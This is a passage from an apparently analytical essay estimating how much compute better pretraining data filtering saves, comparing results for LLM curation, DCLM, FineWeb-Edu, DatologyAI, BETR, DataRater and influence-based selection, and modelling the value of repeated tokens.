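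Some public text is not in web pages. The Olmo 3 team converted a large collection of academic PDFs to plain text, and the 22.3 million longest documents alone contain 640 billion tokens. Such sources add to the supply of text but are outside the fixed web crawl that defines the ceiling.

### A language model as the curator

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) provides strong evidence that much of the text strict filters reject is useful. The argument for a low ceiling treats most of that text as useless. Developers rely on simple rules and small classifiers because the web is too large for methods that need much more compute. Liang instead used a large language model (LLM) for both text extraction and filtering. Guided by a written specification of useful training data, the LLM reads the raw HTML of a page and either turns it into training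 text or discards it. The specification can describe useful information directly, so in principle this method could keep a terse workshop manual that a classifier trained on friendly explanations might reject.

From a fixed pool of Common Crawl data, the LLM curator kept 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters on each selection. On two evaluation suites, the models trained on the LLM's selection had lower bits per byte than those trained on either baseline, by up to 12.9 percent. If the text the baselines rejected were mostly harmful, adding so much of it should have made the models worse.

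The LLM's selection is 13.5 times as large as DCLM's but only 1.3 times as large as Nemotron-CC's, so Nemotron-CC's method already produces about ten times as many tokens as DCLM's from this pool. Most of the increase over DCLM therefore doesn't require an LLM curator, because DCLM is unusually strict and Nemotron-CC uses a looser set of classifiers. The more surprising result is that the LLM's selection was also better than both baselines.

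The 12.9 percent improvement is the largest gap that Liang observed. Converting it into a compute multiplier requires knowing how quickly performance on those evaluation suites improves with compute. A larger dataset also lets a model train on more text before repeating any, so some of the improvement may come from the quantity of text and some from its quality.

Running an LLM on every page would take too much compute at web scale, so Liang trained a cascade of three much smaller models to imitate it. The cascade consists of a word-based classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters, and a BERT model (a type of network that labels text) with 68 million. In a typical cascade, the model that uses the least compute handles the obvious cases and passes the rest on. Liang's cascade agreed with the LLM on whether to keep or discard a page 94.6 percent of the time.

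High agreement is easier to reach when most pages are bad. If the LLM kept 20 percent of pages, a program that discarded everything would agree with it 80 percent of the time. The cascade and the LLM disagreed on 5.4 percent of pages, which in this example would equal more than a quarter of the number the LLM kept.

The cascade did better than the LLM it imitated, lowering the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1 percent on the models with 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters. This may be because it needed less compute per page and could run on more pages, which would give the models more fresh text. Or some of its disagreements with the LLM may have been improvements, which would mean that the LLM's selection was not the best possible one either.

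Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. That is 4.5 times the size of DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion, compared with a ratio of 13.5 in the controlled comparison. The two ratios can differ because released datasets come from different crawls and their makers remove duplicates in different ways. For the same reason, 51 trillion tokens (3.8 trillion times 13.5) is not a sound estimate of how much good training text Common Crawl holds.

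Atlantic-CC is about 7 percent of the size of the 240-trillion-token DCLM pool, or about 5 percent of a 360-trillion-token archive, so a good filter still keeps only a few percent of raw web text. But under the formula above, Atlantic-CC's 17.1 trillion tokens are enough for a single-pass, compute-optimal run of about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twenty times as much as DCLM-Baseline allows. This weakens the argument for a low ceiling, because a developer can use much more compute before having to repeat good text or accept worse text.

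### Better extraction or better selection

Only some of this increase comes from selection, because the LLM curator replaces the extraction program as well as the filter. Li and colleagues' comparison of extractors helps separate the effects of extraction and selection. The table below shows their results for models with about 7 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens. The benchmark average is an updated version of DCLM's.

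| Extraction and filter | Tokens available | Benchmark average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse, top 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| resiliparse, top 15% | 540 billion | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| resiliparse, top 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| Three programs, top 11% of each | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| Three programs, top 15% for two of them | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |

Pooling the output of three programs with the same strict filter gave 46 percent more text. The 71 percent increase reported earlier also required a looser filter for two of the programs. Loosening the filter on one program's output gave almost as much text but lowered the MMLU score by 5.5 points, compared with about 2 points for the pooled version. Each row comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

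Extraction can also damage pages that survive the filter, and a token count doesn't measure this damage. Li and colleagues collected pages with data tables and trained models on a mix that included them. On questions about tables, the models scored 11.9 when resiliparse extracted the pages, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText, which usually deletes tables.

We can use these figures to roughly divide the 13.5-fold increase into its causes. Pooling extraction programs gives about 1.5 times as much text. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, removing DCLM's deduplication and quality classifier would raise the yield about sixfold, from 2.1 to 13 percent. Together, these changes would give about nine times as much text, so if Liang's pool is similar, the LLM must also keep many pages that the simple rules reject. This fits NVIDIA's finding that those rules throw away good documents.

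The division is uncertain because the factors overlap. An LLM may extract text much better than all three conventional programs, in which case extraction would account for more of the gain and selection for less. A direct test would apply DCLM's filter to the LLM-extracted text and the LLM's decisions to text from resiliparse.

Some of the gain from model-based curation may also come from changing the text. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to extract a page's main content and then keep the page, cut noisy passages, delete the page, or rewrite it if it is informative but badly written. Models with 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored 3.8 to 4.7 percent higher, in relative terms, when trained on the resulting text than when trained on the strongest alternative from the same crawl. Any gain from edited or rewritten pages doesn't count towards the ceiling.

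## Measuring what published filters have saved

Measuring how much compute a filter saves requires training runs on both the filtered data and a baseline, because the savings can't be calculated from the amount of text the filter keeps. The broadest public set of such runs comes from the September 2026 essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, which compares datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025.

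### Public datasets from 2019 to 2025

For each year, the researchers chose one public dataset and one open model recipe, meaning the architecture, the optimiser and the training settings. The datasets run from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb, and the recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The researchers trained combinations of the two from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations, each about 3.2 times the last. They measured the multiplier in three steps:

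1. At each budget, train models of several sizes and find the size with the lowest held-out loss. The held-out text can come from the training dataset itself, because this step compares only model sizes.
2. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds and score the models on OLMES, the ten-test average described earlier.
3. Plot the average score against compute for each dataset, and read off the multiplier at the score that the baseline reaches at a chosen budget.

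Every run used the same tokenizer and sequences of 2,048 tokens. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, because the scores depend heavily on it.

At 10¹⁹ operations, data improvements from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12.0-fold, and model recipe improvements reduced it 3.7-fold. A score that takes 10¹⁹ operations on OpenWebText takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ on Ultra-FineWeb. Both budgets are within the tested range, so this comparison involves no extrapolation.

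The gain from data averages 1.51 times a year, compared with 1.24 times for model recipes. Newer datasets generally did better, but progress wasn't steady. The Pile did so much worse than OpenWebText that the researchers had to extrapolate to get its multiplier, and a study that ended with the Pile would have found that public data had got worse. They expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales because it is much bigger.

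The yearly data gain has a one-standard-deviation range of 1.45 to 1.57, which compounds to about 9 to 15 over six years. This range covers noise in the scores and the fitted curves, but not the choice of datasets or benchmarks. The researchers warn that a different dataset for a given year could change the result considerably, and that the best data for coding or problem-solving tests would probably be very different.

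They also doubt that the whole gain carries over to large models. Poor text takes up some of the limited capacity that a small model needs for better text. A large model may be able to train on mediocre text without much harm, and a strict filter might make it train on the same pages dozens of times. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter run described earlier, which is small by current standards, used 570 times as much compute as the largest run in this experiment.

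### What the 12-fold gain includes

Reddit's voters had already done some of the filtering for OpenWebText, so the gain over a raw crawl might well be larger than 12. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that WebText, the GPT-2 dataset that OpenWebText imitates, included only pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3.

However, broader crawls and better text extraction account for part of the 12-fold gain. Extraction alone can matter as much as a quality classifier. In Li and colleagues' tests, using a specialised extractor instead of Common Crawl's ready-made text raised the average score by at least 3.4 points. At the same scale, applying the quality classifier to text that had already passed the simple rules raised that average by 2.7 points.

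One of these effects raises the figure and the other lowers it, and nobody has measured how large each one is. The actual saving from filtering could therefore be larger or smaller than 12-fold.

### DCLM against finished models

DCLM's best-known results, published in 2024, compare its models with other developers' finished models. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline. It scored 63.7 on MMLU, close to the 66.2 of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and used 6.6 times less compute. It also beat MAP-Neo, then the best model trained on open data, by 6.6 points with 40 percent less compute. A shorter run on 280 billion tokens beat Llama 2 7B by 5 points with 7 times less compute.

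These ratios aren't strict compute multipliers, because the models being compared didn't score the same. Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher on all three averages that Li and colleagues reported. Llama 2 7B scored lower on MMLU but higher on the broadest measure, an average of 53 tasks, by 34.1 to 31.8.

The models also differ in ways unrelated to filtering. Meta heavily overtrained Llama 3 8B, using about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 400 for the DCLM model. Extra tokens improve a small model only slowly at that point, so almost any shorter run would look efficient by comparison. Li and colleagues also added code and mathematics datasets to their long run, and they could not have obtained those datasets by filtering a web crawl.

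Their comparison with FineWeb-Edu is much cleaner, since they trained all four models themselves at the same size of 7 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Tokens | 22-task average | MMLU | 53-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3 | 25.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8 | 31.8 |

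DCLM-Baseline gave better scores with 140 billion tokens than FineWeb-Edu did with 280 billion, so its multiplier is above 2 on every measure. We can estimate it more closely from the gain per doubling of tokens, which was 3.2 points for FineWeb-Edu on the 22-task average. At 140 billion tokens, DCLM-Baseline scored 5.4 points higher than FineWeb-Edu, equivalent to 1.7 doublings, or a multiplier of 3.2. The same calculation gives 2.1 on MMLU and 2.3 on the 53-task average. These estimates come from single runs and assume that each doubling adds the same number of points.

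The ranking holds at larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites NVIDIA's runs with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, where a ten-task average was 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 for DCLM and 60.1 for the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) report that Nemotron-CC leads DCLM by 5.6 points on MMLU. We can't convert these gaps into multipliers without a second run at another budget. Nemotron-CC's lead also comes partly from synthetic rewriting, which *Physics of Language Models* cites as a likely reason for its quality.

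### Comparisons within one pool

The best way to isolate a filter's effect is to compare its output with the pool it selected from. FineWeb-Edu differs from FineWeb only in being filtered by an educational classifier. Penedo and colleagues trained a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each. Filtering raised accuracy on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent and on the ARC science questions from 46 to 57 percent.

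Penedo and colleagues measure their headline saving against another baseline, the web portion of a dataset called Matrix. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix needed about 300 billion. They describe this as almost ten times fewer tokens, though the ratio is closer to 8. A model trained on FineWeb itself ended at about 33 percent after 350 billion tokens, so by their figures the classifier reduced the tokens needed for roughly that score by a factor of around 9.

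This saving is large, but it was measured on one favourable test. MMLU offers four answers per question, so random guessing scores 25 percent, and a model at 33 percent has only just begun to improve on chance. The scores also come from only 1,000 of the questions, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points. FineWeb-Edu needed roughly nine times as many tokens to go from 33.6 to 37 percent, so an error of 1.5 points could change the multiplier by a factor of more than 2.5. Both models answered the same questions, which probably cancels some of that error.

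The FineWeb-Edu model predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than the FineWeb model did, but it predicted general web pages and Reddit posts worse. The classifier's multiplier would therefore be below 1 if it were measured by loss on general web text.

Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of DCLM's classifier in *Predictive Data Selection*. They took 300 billion tokens of web text that had already passed the simple rules and deduplication, and used the classifier to select a tenth of it. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on those 30 billion tokens averaged 31.2 across seven tasks. The same model trained on all 300 billion averaged 31.3, so the classifier saved nearly a factor of 10 in training compute.

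The average hides large differences between tasks. The model trained on selected text did better on ARC's easier questions (45.2 vs. 42.2) but worse at guessing the last word of a passage (22.2 vs. 27.6). The MMLU results were mostly noise, because every model scored close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

Both experiments also kept the model the same size while the number of tokens grew, which exaggerates the saving. Suppose a model's reducible loss has two equal parts, one that falls with model size and one that falls with tokens, each with an exponent of 0.3. Ten times as many tokens halves the second part and leaves the first unchanged, so the reducible loss falls by 25 percent. A developer who could also enlarge the model would get the same improvement with 6.8 times the compute. A tenfold saving in tokens therefore corresponds to a compute multiplier of only 6.8, and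 the gap widens as the baseline run gets longer.

### A vendor's figures

DatologyAI, which sells data curation to companies that train models, reported the savings from its pipeline in its November 2024 *Technical Deep-Dive*. It had applied the pipeline to RedPajama, an open dataset of web pages, code, books and academic papers. The company trained models with 2.7 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens from each of several datasets. It then checked how few tokens of its curated data were enough to match each other dataset's average score on 15 benchmarks.

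| Baseline | Saving with five worked examples in the prompt | Saving with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama, after exact deduplication | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.3 or 3.4 | 2.8 |

DatologyAI gives 3.3 for DCLM in one place and 3.4 in another. Changing the format of the test questions lowers the saving over FineWeb-Edu from 4.6 to 3.4, and also changes which baseline looks weakest and by how much.

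Besides filtering, the pipeline adds text that a language model has rephrased and adjusts the shares of web pages, code and other sources. DatologyAI also trained its filters on examples from the same subject areas as the benchmarks. The company says it limited how often it repeated matching text and checked for leaked test questions, but the choice of examples probably still favours its data on these tests. It doesn't say how much of the saving comes from filtering alone.

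A smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 53.1 percent after training on 60 billion tokens of DatologyAI's data, but only 51.1 percent after 600 billion tokens of RedPajama. The multiplier is therefore above 10, though the tested range is too short to give an exact figure. Some of that multiplier reflects the limits of a small model already trained on more than 450 tokens per parameter.

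### When multipliers can be chained

The 12-fold gain from 2019 to 2025 overlaps with DatologyAI's 7.7-fold gain, so multiplying them to get a 92-fold saving in compute would count some of the improvement twice. The 12-fold gain ends at Ultra-FineWeb, but DatologyAI's starts at RedPajama, a much weaker dataset.

To see when multiplication does work, let C_A, C_B and C_C be the compute needed to reach one particular score with datasets A, B and C. Then

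C_A / C_C = (C_A / C_B) × (C_B / C_C)

The two C_B terms cancel only if they are equal, so both comparisons have to use the same middle dataset, target score, benchmarks and training method.

DatologyAI's multipliers of 7.7 over RedPajama and 3.4 over DCLM-Baseline imply that DCLM saves a factor of 2.3 over RedPajama only if the savings are the same at the two scores where they were measured. The company measured the 7.7 at RedPajama's final score of 52.0 percent and the 3.4 at DCLM's final score of 56.1 percent. Dividing one by the other therefore compares the 23 billion tokens of DatologyAI's data needed for the lower score with the 53 billion needed for the higher one. The same method would put DCLM at 1.4 times FineWeb-Edu, well below what Li and colleagues' direct comparison gives.

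Gains from a single experiment can also fail to multiply. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, the separate gains were 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from model recipes, which multiply to 44. When the researchers changed both together, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores at one budget. But independent effects on scores evidently don't mean that the compute savings multiply.

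*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides multipliers for filtering that can be validly chained. The team trained 53 models on each dataset, with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, and fitted curves to predict the score at the best model size for any budget. On web text that had passed only light rule-based filtering, the team's selection method had a multiplier of 4.7 over no further filtering and 1.8 over DCLM's classifier. Both comparisons use the same pool, benchmarks and training method, so we can divide 4.7 by 1.8 to find that DCLM's classifier reduces compute by a factor of about 2.6 relative to the lightly filtered pool. This assumes that the multipliers stay roughly constant across budgets.

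The team repeated the comparison on Nemotron-CC, where its method had multipliers of 4.7 over the whole dataset and 2.5 over DCLM's classifier. The ratio of the two implies that the classifier saves a factor of only 1.9 on this dataset. Nemotron-CC had fewer duplicates and already included synthetic text, which may have left less for the filter to improve.

The factor of 2.6 is far below the 10 that Shum and colleagues' results imply for the same classifier on similar text. Their fixed model size accounts for some of the difference. They also used fewer and partly different benchmarks, and tested one small model instead of fitting a curve. For a developer who can choose the model size, 2.6 is the better estimate of what a strict classifier saves over rule-cleaned web text. It leaves out the compute that the simple rules also save.

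The table lists the main measurements. Where the model size is fixed, the multiplier is a saving in tokens.

| Better data | Baseline | Multiplier | Measure | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-FineWeb | OpenWebText | 12.0 | Ten-task average | 10¹⁹ operations |
| DCLM's classifier | Rule-cleaned web text | About 2.6, by division | Ten-task average | 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, best model size |
| DCLM's classifier | Nemotron-CC, including synthetic text | About 1.9, by division | Ten-task average | 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, best model size |
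| DCLM's classifier | Rule-cleaned web text | About 10 | Seven-task average | 1 billion parameters, 30 against 300 billion tokens |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | About 9 | MMLU | 1.71 billion parameters, 38 against 350 billion tokens |
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix, web portion | About 8 | MMLU | 1.71 billion parameters, 38 against 300 billion tokens |
| DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | 2.1 to 3.2 | MMLU and two broader averages | 7 billion parameters, 140 to 280 billion tokens |
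| DCLM-Baseline with code and mathematics | Llama 3 8B's private data | 6.6, at slightly lower scores | MMLU and two broader averages | 7 and 8 billion parameters, 2.6 against 15 trillion tokens |
| DatologyAI, including synthetic text | RedPajama | 7.7 | 15-task average, five examples | 2.7 billion parameters, 180 billion baseline tokens |
| DatologyAI, including synthetic text | FineWeb-Edu | 4.6 | 15-task average, five examples | 2.7 billion parameters, 180 billion baseline tokens |
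| DatologyAI, including synthetic text | DCLM-Baseline | 3.3 or 3.4 | 15-task average, five examples | 2.7 billion parameters, 180 billion baseline tokens |

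## Testing how much a better ranking of documents could add

DCLM's classifier uses only single words and word pairs, yet filtering with it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6 compared with rule-cleaned web text. A selector with more information might choose better documents from the same pool, and the extra saving would show how far existing filters are from the ceiling.

We can estimate how much a better ranking could add with a simple model. Suppose every document has a fixed training value, and these values and the filter's scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. At a given retention rate, the filter raises the average value of the text it keeps by r times as much as a perfect ranking would. If both keep the top 10 percent, a perfect ranking raises the average by 1.75 standard deviations, and a filter with r = 0.5 raises it by 0.88. Nobody can measure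 r directly, because finding each document's value would require separate training runs. Researchers instead build selectors with information that ordinary filters lack, and check whether models trained on the selected text improve.

### Ranking documents by similarity to benchmarks

The most direct test gives the selector the benchmarks themselves. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the source of the 2.6 figure, introduces a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). It works as follows:

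1. Convert more than 14,000 questions and answers from ten benchmarks, along with a sample of 10 million web documents, into vectors, so that texts with similar content lie close together.
2. For each question, rank the 10 million documents by how close they are to it.
3. Score each document by its best rank on any of these lists.
4. Train a word-based classifier to tell the top-scoring 10 percent of documents from the rest.
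5. Run the classifier on the whole pool and keep the top 10 percent of tokens.

A document reached the top 10 percent only if it was among the 0.002 percent of documents (about 200 out of 10 million) closest to at least one question. When the team instead rewarded documents for being fairly close to many questions, the benchmark average fell from 62.2 to 58.2. The questions came from the benchmarks' training sets. Using the test questions gave almost the same result (62.4 vs. 62.3), so leaked answers probably don't explain the gain.

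The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. The abstract reports a compute multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, roughly the average of 1.8 on the rule-cleaned pool and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. It also reports a multiplier of 4.7 over "unfiltered data", which here means those two pools, not a raw crawl. The rule-cleaned pool holds 24 trillion tokens, about a tenth of DCLM's raw text, so the multiplier over raw text should be larger than 4.7.

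The multiplier also varies widely between benchmarks. On the rule-cleaned pool, it ranged from 17.9 for ARC-Easy to 1.3 for WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical tasks, DCLM's classifier saved no compute, while BETR reduced the compute needed by a factor of 9.7. The pool evidently contained a lot of text that helps with practical questions, and DCLM's classifier failed to favour it.

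### What happens on other benchmarks

A selector that targets ten benchmarks may raise scores on those ten without making the model better in general. The team tested this with 39 other benchmarks and built a second version of BETR that targeted those 39. The table shows the average scores of 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the rule-cleaned pool.

| Selection method | The ten benchmarks | The 39 others |
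|---|---|---|
| No further filtering | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

On the 39 benchmarks it didn't target, the first version did no better than no further filtering. On one category of these, symbolic problem solving, it did worse (20.8 vs. 22.5). On Nemotron-CC, however, BETR targeting the ten scored 48.5 on the other 39, compared with 45.0 for no further filtering and 50.4 for DCLM's classifier.

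The second version gives a better estimate of the general headroom because its designers held out the ten benchmarks used to judge it. Its multiplier on those ten was 3.1 over the rule-cleaned pool and 3.0 over Nemotron-CC. Dividing by the multipliers for DCLM's classifier, 2.6 and 1.9, gives an extra saving of a factor of about 1.2 on the rule-cleaned pool and 1.6 on Nemotron-CC. Even the smaller saving is uncertain, because in the table the second version beats DCLM's classifier by only 0.2 points on the ten benchmarks, and the average varies by about that much between identical runs with different random seeds.

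These two selectors reached nearly the same scores, even though only 32 percent of the documents they ranked in the top tenth were the same. Many selections may be of similar quality, which could make a much better one hard to find. But both methods could also be missing the same useful documents.

### Using a language model's judgement

Another way to add information is to have a strong language model judge documents, then train a small classifier to imitate it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a classifier, trained on several hundred thousand judged documents. The company also built a reference ranking of roughly 100 other documents by having a language model compare them in pairs. The new classifier had a rank correlation of 0.88 with this reference (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship), compared with 0.37 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and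 0.02 for DCLM's.

Reflection AI then trained models of several sizes on English web text that each classifier had sorted into quality tiers, repeating the better tiers on the same schedule for every classifier. The new classifier reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.35 compared with DCLM's, measured by held-out loss on web text. That is a modest gain for a ranking that agrees so much better with the judge. There may be little left to gain from better ranking, or the judge's ratings may be only loosely related to what lowers loss on ordinary web pages. Only the English web text differed between the runs, so any other data in the mix would have diluted the effect.

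### Learning from the effect of each document

A selector can also rank documents by their influence, which is the change in a model's loss on some reference text after the model trains on a given document. Measuring influence for billions of documents would take too much compute, so researchers measure it for a sample and train a small model to predict it for the rest.

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, extended this idea to combinations of documents. They took a partly trained language model, trained it briefly on each of 80,000 pairs of documents, and recorded the change in its loss on 128 instruction-following examples. They then trained a predictor on these results. Before training adjusts its two constants, its formula for documents A and B is

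influence of the pair = I_A + (1 − s) × I_B

where I_A and I_B are the separate influences and s is a learned similarity between −1 and 1. If s is 1, the second document adds nothing. If s is 0, it adds its full influence, and if s is −1, it adds twice that.

They tested the method on text that had already passed DCLM's full pipeline. Averaged over 22 tasks, a model with 412 million parameters scored 23.5 with the selected text and 21.4 with a random sample. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 30.7 and 29.5. The larger run used three times as much training compute and scored 8.1 points higher than the smaller one when both used random samples. At that rate, the gains from selection are equivalent to increasing training compute by factors of roughly 1.3 for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. These estimates are rough and probably low, because the smaller model was heavily overtrained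 and the larger one was not. Selection took 12 percent of total compute in the smaller run and 7 percent in the larger.

### DataRater

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, took a different approach at Google DeepMind. Instead of predicting measured influences, they trained a scoring model directly to make another model learn faster. The scoring model, called the DataRater, is a transformer with 50 million parameters. Its training repeats these steps:

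1. The DataRater gives a score φ(x) to each passage x in a training batch.
2. The scores become weights that add up to 1, with each passage's weight equal to e^φ(x) divided by the sum of e^φ over the batch.
3. A language model with 400 million parameters trains on the batch, and passages with larger weights have more effect on its parameters.
4. After two such updates, the researchers measure the language model's loss on held-out text.
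5. An algorithm works backwards through both updates to calculate how each parameter of the DataRater affected that loss, and adjusts the DataRater to lower it.

The team used eight language models at once and averaged the adjustments. They restarted the models periodically so that the DataRater would be trained on models at different stages of training. Once trained, the DataRater scores passages, and the developer discards the lowest-scoring share. The held-out text came from the same dataset as the training text, so the method did not target any benchmark.

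The team tested it on the Pile, on C4 (an older web dataset cleaned with simple rules), and on a version of C4 without most of that cleaning. The table shows the results for models with 1 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Dataset | Share discarded | Loss on the same dataset, before and after | HellaSwag, before and after |
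|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08, 2.03 | 41.5, 46.2 |
| C4, less cleaned | 50% | 1.64, 1.59 | 35.0, 36.9 |
| C4 | 10% | 2.64, 2.63 | 50.3, 50.8 |

The DataRater's largest saving was 46.6 percent of training compute, a multiplier of about 1.9. It saved considerable compute on the two noisier datasets but little on C4, where some scores never reached those of the model trained on the full dataset. The 46.6 percent accounts for the compute used to score passages, but not for the compute used to train the DataRater, which was 58.4 percent of that used in one 1-billion-parameter run. A developer who trained only one such model would therefore use 12 percent more compute in total than without the DataRater. Training two would use 17 percent less, and the saving would grow with further or larger runs.

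The less-cleaned version of C4 also shows how much the target matters. Simple cleaning rules raised HellaSwag accuracy from 35.0 to 50.3, while the DataRater raised it only to 36.9. Calian and colleagues had trained the DataRater to lower loss on noisy web text, so text that helped a model predict the noise counted as valuable. They acknowledge that the choice of target determines which text the DataRater rates highly. The result therefore doesn't show that hand-written rules rank documents better than a learned selector.

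More recent work has tried to make influence estimates more reliable. *BLISS* (2025) argues that measuring influence over a single training step misses effects that build up over a full run, and trains its scoring model to account for them. *GRASP* (2026) reports that its scores improved held-out loss in small runs on two model families, which suggests the scores aren't specific to one model design. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), which applies influence to code, warns that small predictors limit accuracy and that relying too heavily on influence can make the data less diverse.

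### Why none of these gains is an upper bound

If a selector achieves some multiplier, the ceiling must be at least that high for the same pool, yardstick and budget. BETR's result therefore means that the ceiling for its ten benchmarks is at least 4.7 over rule-cleaned text. But even many failed attempts to beat BETR wouldn't prove that 4.7 is the maximum, because a better selection might still exist.

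If each document's value were independent of the others, as the bell-curve model assumes, we could find the maximum by scoring every document, sorting the list and keeping the top. Reflection AI uses such a calculation to compare filters, plotting the highest average judge score that any filter could reach after removing a given amount of text. This works for judge scores because a document's score doesn't depend on what else is in the dataset.

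A document's training value depends on which other documents are chosen. A second explanation of the same theorem is usually worth less than the first. Documents can also make each other more valuable, as in Yu and colleagues' example of an exercise that uses the greatest common divisor and a text that defines it. They found that selection by individual influence and selection by group influence diverged after about a hundred documents, less than a single batch in modern training. In a short test of 100 training steps, they repeatedly added whichever document most improved the group already chosen. This nearly doubled the gain, so selectors that score documents one at a time probably miss a substantial saving in compute.

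Adding the best next document in this way is called greedy selection. The standard mathematical guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply here, because pairs like the exercise and the definition are worth more together than separately. If extra documents never did harm and only ever overlapped in value, greedy selection would achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible gain, and dividing its gain by 0.63 would give a true upper bound.

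Testing every possible selection is infeasible because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 documents from 100, and each would need its own training run. Calian and colleagues note that choosing the best subset is NP-hard even for simple linear models, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. *CoLoR-Filter*, which selects data using the losses of two small models, is also based on the premise that finding the optimal subset is intractable.

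The DataRater avoids the search by giving each document a continuous weight instead of keeping or discarding it. In principle, the best possible weighting would provide an upper bound, because choosing a subset amounts to giving some documents zero weight, so the best weighting must be at least as good as the best subset. But the DataRater only approximates the best weighting, using a small network and the effects of two updates at a time, so its result is another lower bound.

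### When a higher score makes the model worse

In the bell-curve model, a stricter filter always raises the average value of the text. In practice it can lower the average, because the score is only a proxy for value and the strictest settings remove whole kinds of text. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) showed this with a classifier that favoured text resembling OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages. As filtering became more aggressive, the share of text resembling books held steady and then dropped sharply. Scores on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell at slightly stricter settings. Medical abstracts and a medical question-answering test followed a similar pattern.

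Newer classifiers have the same problem. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that when the reference set was web pages about mathematics, accuracy on school science questions first rose and then dipped as filtering became stricter, probably because the selected text was too specialised. Yu and colleagues applied FineWeb-Edu's classifier to data that had already passed DCLM's filter. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the world knowledge score rose from 30.8 to 33.6, but the reading comprehension score fell from 22.1 to 14.7, and the overall average was slightly below that of a random sample.

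Targeting a single benchmark has the same effect. When the BETR team targeted only MMLU instead of all ten benchmarks together, the MMLU score rose from 48.9 to 53.0, but LAMBADA fell from 74.0 to 59.2 and the ten-benchmark average fell from 62.3 to 56.9. Targeting more kinds of task helped with tasks outside the target set. As the team added benchmarks from the group of 39, scores on the ten held-out benchmarks barely changed for the first five additions and then improved steadily.

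## Accounting for repeated training on a small filtered set

A stricter filter leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it sooner. How much of the filter's gain is left depends on how much a repeated token improves the model compared with a fresh one.

### A formula for the value of repeated text

The most widely used estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of C4, and fitted this formula to 182 of the runs:

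D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so ten epochs means R = 9. D′ is the number of effective tokens, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated data. The constant R*, fitted at about 15.4, sets how quickly repeats lose value.

The formula assumes that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is δ, the first repeat is worth 1 − δ of a fresh pass, the second (1 − δ)², and so on. The series sums to R* = (1 − δ)/δ, and the exponential closely approximates (1 − δ)^R when δ is small. An R* of 15.4 corresponds to a δ of about 6 percent. Repeated text counts almost as much as fresh text for the first few repeats, because the bracket is still close to 1 + R. As repeats accumulate, the exponential approaches zero and D′ approaches U × (1 + R*), or 16.4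 times the unique text.

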